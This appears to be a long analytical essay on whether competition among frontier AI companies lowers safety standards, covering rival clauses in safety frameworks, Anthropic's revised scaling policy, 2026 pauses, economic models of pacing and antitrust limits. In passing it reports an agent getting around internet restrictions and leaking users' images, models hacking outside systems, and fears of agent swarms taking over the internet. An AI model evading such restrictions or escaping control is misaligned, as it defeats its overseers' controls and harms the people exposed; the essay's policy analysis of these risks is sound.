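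Even if the race is real, it doesn't follow that a country or company should do whatever it takes to win. Lawfare's essay accepts that American superiority in AI has some benefits at the margin, but argues that officials should weigh them against the drawbacks, as they would for any other technology. The AI Impacts post objects to citing the race as a reason to give up on coordination and assuming that the other players will never agree to slow down. In an assurance game, companies that could have all chosen to be careful will race instead if they make that assumption and never check whether it is true.

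## Has competition lowered safety standards so far?

An industry can meet every condition for a race to the bottom without one having happened. To show that one has happened, we would need evidence that safety standards have fallen, that they fell because of what rivals did or seemed about to do, and that they are now lower than the companies would like.

Suppose a developer used to test each model for 12 weeks and now takes four. It may have automated the same tests, in which case its standard hasn't fallen. It may also have dropped tests that never caught anything, or hurried because a rival was about to release a similar model. In that last case, the best evidence of a race would be that the developer would gladly go back to 12 weeks if its rivals did too. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation is right, and all three can be true at once.

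Written promises are easier to compare, because most frontier developers publish a new version of their safety framework when they change it.

### Clauses about rivals

By October 2025, 13 organizations had published a framework. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). At least six of the companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) openly or implicitly considered rivals' models when deciding how much protection their own models needed. The table shows how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their positions.

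| Company | First framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: may loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones. February 2026: the strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2023: no clause about rivals | April 2025: may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
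| Google DeepMind | 2024: no clause about rivals | February 2025: its use of safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. September 2025: drops that sentence, but may relax security if similar public models have less |

Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if a rival was about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI added the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Google DeepMind wrote that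 some of its precautions would help society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

These clauses spread within a few months of Anthropic's October 2024 revision, though Google DeepMind later withdrew part of its own. They allow companies to lower their safeguards, but that doesn't mean any company has. OpenAI would have to announce such a change, and it doesn't appear to have announced one.

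In the same revision, OpenAI also changed its rules for releasing models. It had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). The two rules are hard to compare, because "high" in the new framework describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, and those safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, arguing that it mostly needs society-wide solutions. That looks more like a changed view of the danger than a response to a rival. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the new text as clearer than the old one but too vague about how well safeguards must work to be much of a commitment.

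### Does it matter if a company copies a careless rival?

The argument for these clauses is that one company's precautions achieve little if a criminal can use a rival's unprotected model. Williams and colleagues find this intuitive but think it depends on conditions that may not hold.

Suppose 100 people want to use a well-known company's model for cyberattacks, and a less famous rival with an equally capable model has just dropped its safeguards. If all 100 know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, dropping the well-known company's safeguards too would not help any additional attackers. If only 30 do, it would help 70 more. Two unprotected models may also be more useful to an attacker than one, because they have different strengths.

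The argument is weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot with 10 million users handles suicidal people badly, and a company with 100 million users lowers its own standard to match, the number of people using a chatbot with that flaw rises from 10 million to 110 million. The argument is weakest for loss of control, because each unprotected model adds another chance of an escape, and two escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

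A company also has to establish that its rival's model is as capable as its own and less well protected. Williams and colleagues think both are hard to judge, since companies struggle to assess even their own models and keep some safeguards secret. A company that misjudges its rival will weaken its own safeguards without good reason. Public tests such as FAR.AI's help a little, but they don't cover how a rival protects the models it uses internally.

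Even with perfect information, standards could fall. If every company measures itself against the least careful one, a single defector gives all the others permission to follow. OpenAI's third condition limits this, because companies that all adopted it could never let their standards fall below the first defector's, though they could all end up just above that level.

Standards could also fall through many small steps. Suppose six companies take turns making a change that each considers too small to matter, and each change raises the total danger by 5%. After one round the danger is 34% higher, and after two rounds it is 80% higher, even though no company has broken its own rules.

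Meta's framework has a similar weakness. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, if two companies' models could each help a terrorist build a weapon, neither model is critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the rule.

They compare such reasoning to that of mine owners who employed the same worker at five asbestos mines over his career, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each owner can argue that taking precautions alone would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold every owner liable. A company that adopts a safeguard and later drops it because of a rival might also struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The threat of lawsuits is therefore one reason not to use these clauses.

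### Anthropic's weaker promise

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third version, took effect on February 24 and separated what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

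Anthropic's old policy, for example, required that once its models became capable enough, the company have security that could stop a foreign state from stealing them. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this level of security now appears only among the recommendations.

The new policy still promises delays in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress:

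- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will do at least as well as they have, and delay if it needs to.

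Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at similar cost, but not necessarily a delay.

These promises don't cover the situation that is most dangerous in race models, in which rivals are close together and at least one is careless. OpenAI's best model roughly ties with Anthropic's, and Anthropic can't easily verify every rival's precautions, so neither promise to delay would bind it today. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, from July, adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This statement of intent is weaker than the commitment many people thought Anthropic had made.

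Anthropic's revision comes closer than any other document to meeting all three tests for a race to the bottom. It weakened the company's promise. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The list of recommendations shows what Anthropic would prefer to do if everyone else did it too.

But the revision weakened a promise about future models. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It was responding to what it expected rivals to do, and in an assurance game that expectation is enough to start a race, even if it is wrong.

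Competition was only one reason for the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the highest level of security under discussion isn't currently possible, which would be true even if Anthropic had no rivals. The old policy also discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. It had also always included an escape clause, in a footnote, in case rivals were careless.

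Politics probably had less to do with the policy revision. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* discusses the revision alongside the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect, but Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten the whole policy that day in response.

People outside the company disagree about how bad the change was. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to think that an honest, weaker policy was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying what Anthropic added in return, such as regular public reports on the overall risk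 from its models.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies are to blame for the race because they spent years stalling meaningful regulation. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, competition doesn't fully excuse a company for weakening its standards, because the company helped create that competition.

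### Testing time, safety reports and staff

The most direct sign of a race would be shorter testing. The Decoder mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Testers told the Financial Times that they sometimes had only days to examine a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Greater efficiency could explain some of the difference, since OpenAI's framework relies partly on automated tests and reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies, for cases that need it. But automated tests mostly check for problems people have already thought of, and testers need time to find others. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, but they give less support to the conclusion that the testing got worse.

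Anthropic's changes show how ambiguous such evidence can be. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, the company once finished a round of evaluations three days late. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That is plausible, and a fourfold increase in effective computing power would still trigger an evaluation sooner. But the longer interval also means that a model can improve about twice as much between evaluations.

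In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor. Given the timing, the release date may have influenced the revision, but there is no evidence that pressure from a rival did.

Safety reports have sometimes been late or missing. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The next day, the company promised to keep publishing its findings with every frontier release. That spring, Google published the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. A company in a hurry could easily put off publishing a safety report, but a late report doesn't show that the company skipped any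 tests.

Companies now have less choice about what they disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally, which the law did not require when Anthropic began its policy. Overall, the largest American developers probably disclose more about safety than they did in 2023, though not always on time.

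Changes in staff are harder to interpret. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The new arrangement might bring safety work closer to the people who build the models, or it might leave nobody looking at all the risks together. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before its share sale, which would make pressure from investors a more likely cause than pressure from rivals.

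Resignations such as Leike's and Coxon's show that some well-informed people thought competition was hurting safety. But resignations can also raise safety standards. Siddiqui (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*) links OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September partly to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers.

Safety research seems to be growing. Anthropic has launched several ambitious security projects, and OpenAI says it is using more computing power to study how its models reason. Neither company publishes enough to show whether safety spending is keeping pace with its total budget. If a company doubles its safety staff while tripling its total staff, the share of staff working on safety falls by a third.

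### The pauses of 2026

Competition doesn't completely control AI companies, since OpenAI slowed down in August while its closest rivals carried on. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if their tools let them execute code or reach the internet. Then, on August 7, it warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release.

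OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources toward safety as well.

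OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so a rival that skips it can do about 20% more work with the same equipment. A race to the bottom would be expected to discourage this kind of precaution.

Both leading companies later described further delays. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, says that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. The pause followed several incidents, including one in which an agent got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, reached a public chatbot service and caused users' images to leak. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by six weeks and said no accident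 had prompted the delay.

A six-week delay is a meaningful sacrifice, because Epoch's index usually rises about 1.6 points in that time, twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on September 1. But a delay early in training may not postpone the release by the full six weeks.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. It was facing public anger, planning to sell shares, and short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company without enough chips for its customers may lose less by pausing its research, if it can use some of the same chips to serve them. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The accounts of the later pauses also come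 from companies that were presenting themselves as responsible, and outsiders can't check how much the companies lost by delaying.

The pauses were also short. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards. By September 11, five weeks after the first warning, customers were using it so heavily that OpenAI was running out of capacity. The safeguards may have been good enough to justify the release, but the episode doesn't show that a frontier developer will keep a finished model off the market for months. Alibaba and Moonshot also restricted what they released.

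Despite competition, companies have still been able to accept delays of several weeks, at least after a frightening accident or test result. So far, competition has most clearly affected what they are willing to promise in advance. There is some evidence that it has shortened testing, but very little that a company removed a working safeguard because a rival had done so.

### Standards that rise too slowly

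A company can improve its safeguards every year and still become more dangerous if its models' ability to cause harm grows faster. Suppose its safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempted attacks, and each of the 10 that succeed does $10 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. A year later, the safeguards stop 95 of every 100, but the model is so much more capable that each successful attack does $50 million of damage. The total is now $250 million, even though the safeguards fail half as often.

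Competition can lower safety standards without any company dropping a precaution. If rivals push one another to improve their models faster than they can improve their safeguards, standards fall relative to the danger, even while every company can truthfully say it is doing more on safety than ever.

OpenAI's recent safety measures and proposals are stricter than what it did a year earlier. Before July, it mainly monitored the internal work it considered most dangerous. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxed research and close monitoring of internal models among the company's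 safeguards.

But OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update its rules before any model reached the critical level. It was still rewriting them on August 18, 11 days after warning that Astra might have reached that level. In late September, almost four weeks after confirming that Astra had reached it, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the new practices.

Anthropic could soon be in a similar position. It is close to its own threshold for dramatically faster AI research and may have passed it. At that threshold, its policy recommends that every developer have security strong enough to protect its models from foreign states. Anthropic itself has committed to funding ambitious research into how to build such security.

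## Can the companies slow down together?

If capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, one remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted to be able to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

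Amodei took up the idea on the weekend of September 12. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

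He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take in strict order:

- each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

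Within 24 hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk of xAI had all said they agreed with him, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale.

AI shares fell that week. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet publicly traded, but both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, so they had reason to care. Martin thinks such a reaction gives the companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if their executives are sincere. He describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

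Agreeing with Amodei therefore required little sacrifice, even from a company that would never slow down alone. Altman's delay was a bigger sacrifice, but OpenAI still needed investors. By the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu).

### What the promises require

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page agreement, each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,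 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as complete. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

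The board committee might matter more than the internal team. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the problem but lacked somebody above the executives who would act on the warnings.

In November, Amodei outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following it voluntarily. Congress has not passed any of the three earlier bills on outside evaluation.

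| Step | Whom it binds | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises and contracts | None |
| OpenAI's delayed share sale | OpenAI, by its own choice | None |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, without penalties | None |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Nobody yet | Yes, if it happens |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nobody yet | Possibly |
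| Amodei's proposed law | Nobody unless Congress passes it | Yes, in two of its five parts |

Nothing in the table legally limits how fast a company can develop AI. State safety laws bind developers, but they don't limit speed either. The public might accept such a limit. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

### When two firms can hold back by themselves

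Companies might slow down without a law if it were in their own interest. Fudenberg and Koh ask when it would be, using a model of two firms. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the leader gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does.

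Suppose α is 40% a year and β is 20%. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 20% a year. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and both firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by only 10% a year, but without risk. Suppose also that the firms discount future money at 30% a year and that the risk is the same however far ahead of safety they are. The table shows what each firm is worth, as a multiple of its current yearly profit, if both start level with safety.

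| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Both race | Both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | Racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing |

If both firms slow down, each loses 10 percentage points of growth. When the risk is 5%, slowing down isn't worth that loss to either firm, even if they trust each other completely, so both race.

A firm that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth instead of 10, because its rival keeps growing at its expense. At a risk of 15%, a firm is better off slowing down if its rival will too, but better off racing if its rival never slows down. Two firms can therefore settle into either slowing down together or racing, depending on what they expect of each other.

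At 25%, the risk is larger than the cost of slowing down alone. A firm that is ahead will slow down even if its rival keeps racing, because until the rival catches up, the leader's own capability is what puts both in danger. Permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In general, the two cutoffs are

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety knowledge advanced at three-quarters of full speed, they would fall from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%, and a 15% risk would be enough to rule out permanent racing.

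Starting late makes restraint harder. If two evenly matched firms' capabilities are already ahead of safety, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, losing growth while their existing models remain dangerous. With the numbers above, they would wait up to about one year at a risk of 15% and about two years at 25%. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. So Amodei's fear that capabilities will soon outrun anyone's ability to control them is a reason to slow down soon, even for companies that care only about profit.

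Secrecy about undeployed models hinders pacing most at intermediate levels of risk. In the example, pacing is impossible when the risk is below 10%. At 11%, it is possible with a delay of up to about six months between building a model and deploying it, and at 15%, with a delay of up to about three years. Above 20%, it is possible with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an embedded evaluator who reported on unreleased models would shorten or remove the delay.

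This version of the model assumes that a hidden system can't hurt anyone until its maker deploys it, which the attack on Hugging Face contradicts. It also assumes that both firms know how large the risk is, but real executives disagree about it, and one who believes the risk is 5% will want to race no matter what a more worried rival does. The model covers only two firms, and in the price-fixing experiments unspoken restraint became much rarer with three or four.

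### Three labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much a rule binding every company could achieve. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote a fixed 5% of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between customers and capability research.

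Danger rises with capability and the speed of change. It falls as safety knowledge builds up, which takes time. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Otherwise, the labs compete for a prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it. A one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance from 33% to 55%.

The table compares several cases. The common rule is the research share that maximizes the three labs' combined payoff.

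| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

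The common rule nearly stops capability research at first, which is far more drastic than what Amodei proposes. The share of computing power spent on this research has to be tiny because each lab's computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that halves its share from 50% to 25% finishes only about four months later. The rule that limits the delay to a year seems closer to what governments might accept, and it still removes more than a third of the risk.

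To see why the labs race, consider what would persuade one of them to take a month longer. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, because the only cost of waiting is that they get their money later. A racing lab accepts it only if the hazard falls by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, this comes to 8.25 points, 33 times as much.

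The first term is 0.75 instead of 0.25 because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard its speed creates. The other two labs bear the rest, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The second term, 7.5, comes from the contest for the prize.

The contest's share of the danger depends on which force we remove first, so the contest doesn't necessarily cause ten times as much danger as the externality. If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If we remove the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the gap. The results differ because each force strengthens the other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard will hurry for a much smaller prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains about 65% of the gap.

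If the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same, adding labs makes each one hurry more, as the last rows of the table show. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, the labs may slow down somewhat once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

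Full openness would work just as well as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each would bear the full hazard of its own work. In practice, labs fall well short of this because they publish late and keep some research to themselves. Foreign rivals can also read whatever they publish.

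The Accord doesn't slow the race at all in this model, because each lab gains as much from hurrying as before. Its audits could still lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety research, though the Accord doesn't require any particular amount. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also race faster. That is a slightly bigger drop than one lab's restraint achieves. With the same safety share, a common rule would bring the chance down to 4%.

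### How much of this is evidence?

These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% as a starting assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest, κ, to the value that would make them do so, rather than measuring it. The chance of catastrophe would be 49% if the contest were half as strong and 81% if it were twice as strong.

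Lowering the starting value from 75% to 25% shrinks the gap between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the externality becomes the larger cause. With a starting value below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed research share. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though these aren't conditional on companies racing through the whole takeoff period. The conclusion that a common rule does much more than one company's restraint seems more reliable than any particular number.

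The two models also differ on whether companies need a government to slow down. In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share for the whole period and can't punish a rival for speeding up, so a voluntary agreement on speed fails. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and respond, so a large enough danger can restrain them without any law. Real companies respond to one another, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they can't see most of what their rivals are doing, and there are more than two of them. A voluntary slowdown therefore looks possible only among a few leading companies with much better monitoring than exists today.

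### Would an agreement be legal?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare gives a coordinated pause as an example of a hard case. From a customer's point of view, such a pause is an agreement among rivals not to offer a better product.

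A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow a defense that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

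Felstead (2026) raised the antitrust problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated, verified pause. He had warned in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of antitrust law may discourage even joint safety testing and shared research. Exchanging access to unreleased models is legally less certain than milder forms of cooperation. Even the Accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Judging by the price-fixing experiments, regular talks would help a group of six hold back, which is why competition authorities distrust such talks.

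Antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Under an existing statute on joint research, the Justice Department judges qualifying joint ventures and the setting of technical standards by the rule of reason. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about research speed from agreements about prices or output. In the model, a lab that slows down moves computing power from research to its customers, so it can serve more of them with its existing AI systems. An ordinary cartel, by contrast, sells less to charge more. But the lab's customers also wait longer for better systems, and because the model doesn't include prices, it can't show whether they are better off overall.

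Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A law ordering each company to slow down would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't conspired. But the government would have to support such a law, and so far it has preferred to let companies police themselves.

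### Catching a company that cheats

Even if an exemption made an agreement legal, companies might not keep it. Suppose the three labs in Gan's model adopt the common rule and one secretly goes back to full speed. It finishes in 18 months instead of 69, and its lead would be larger still if the agreed pace were slower. If nobody catches it, its chance of winning the prize is about 96%. By the model's payoff formula, it expects to earn about 40% more than it would by complying, even though the chance of catastrophe for everyone rises from 6% to about 40%.

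Evaluators inside a company could check how it uses its chips. A limit on research computing might be easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because nobody would need to measure how capable a model is. But safety work and capability work overlap. A company could describe the same training run as safety work, because it makes an agent follow instructions more reliably, or as capability work, because it makes the agent more useful.

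Competition from foreign developers limits how long American companies can agree to slow down. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the US lead. That holds for a delay of a few weeks, but the closest Chinese company was only a little over four months behind in September. Even the one-year delay in Gan's table is more than twice that long, so it would use up the lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

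### Who gains from a slowdown?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that will keep others out, and ask why the companies don't simply slow down by themselves. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the July letter, "They could just stop." He has a point, although one company's restraint wouldn't solve the problem. In Gan's model, one lab acting alone would achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would. Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses show that some restraint is possible without federal action.

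*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. It compares him to a drug company that designs an approval process so expensive that no generic drug can pass it. The piece criticizes his proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, which it treats as a restriction on open-source AI.

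Rules with high fixed costs do carry this danger. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, they would take half the revenue of a startup that brings in $100 million, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. A rule against publishing model weights could also remove the cheap models that limit what the leaders can charge.

A speed limit at the frontier has nearly the opposite effect. If it applies only to the most capable models, the companies behind the leaders catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader slows down while its rival keeps going until the two are level. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for such a limit. The limit could still suit the leaders if it kept every company in its current position, or if a newcomer needed a license before it could approach the frontier.

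The fact that the companies would profit from slowing down doesn't prove bad faith. Under the common rule in Gan's model, each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times what it is in the race, almost entirely because the labs are much more likely to survive. Both companies that sincerely feared a catastrophe and companies that cared only about their own profits would want such a rule. But the rule in the model maximizes only the labs' payoffs. It leaves out patients who would wait years longer for a cure and people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would kill, so the companies should not be the only ones to choose the right speed or the exemptions.
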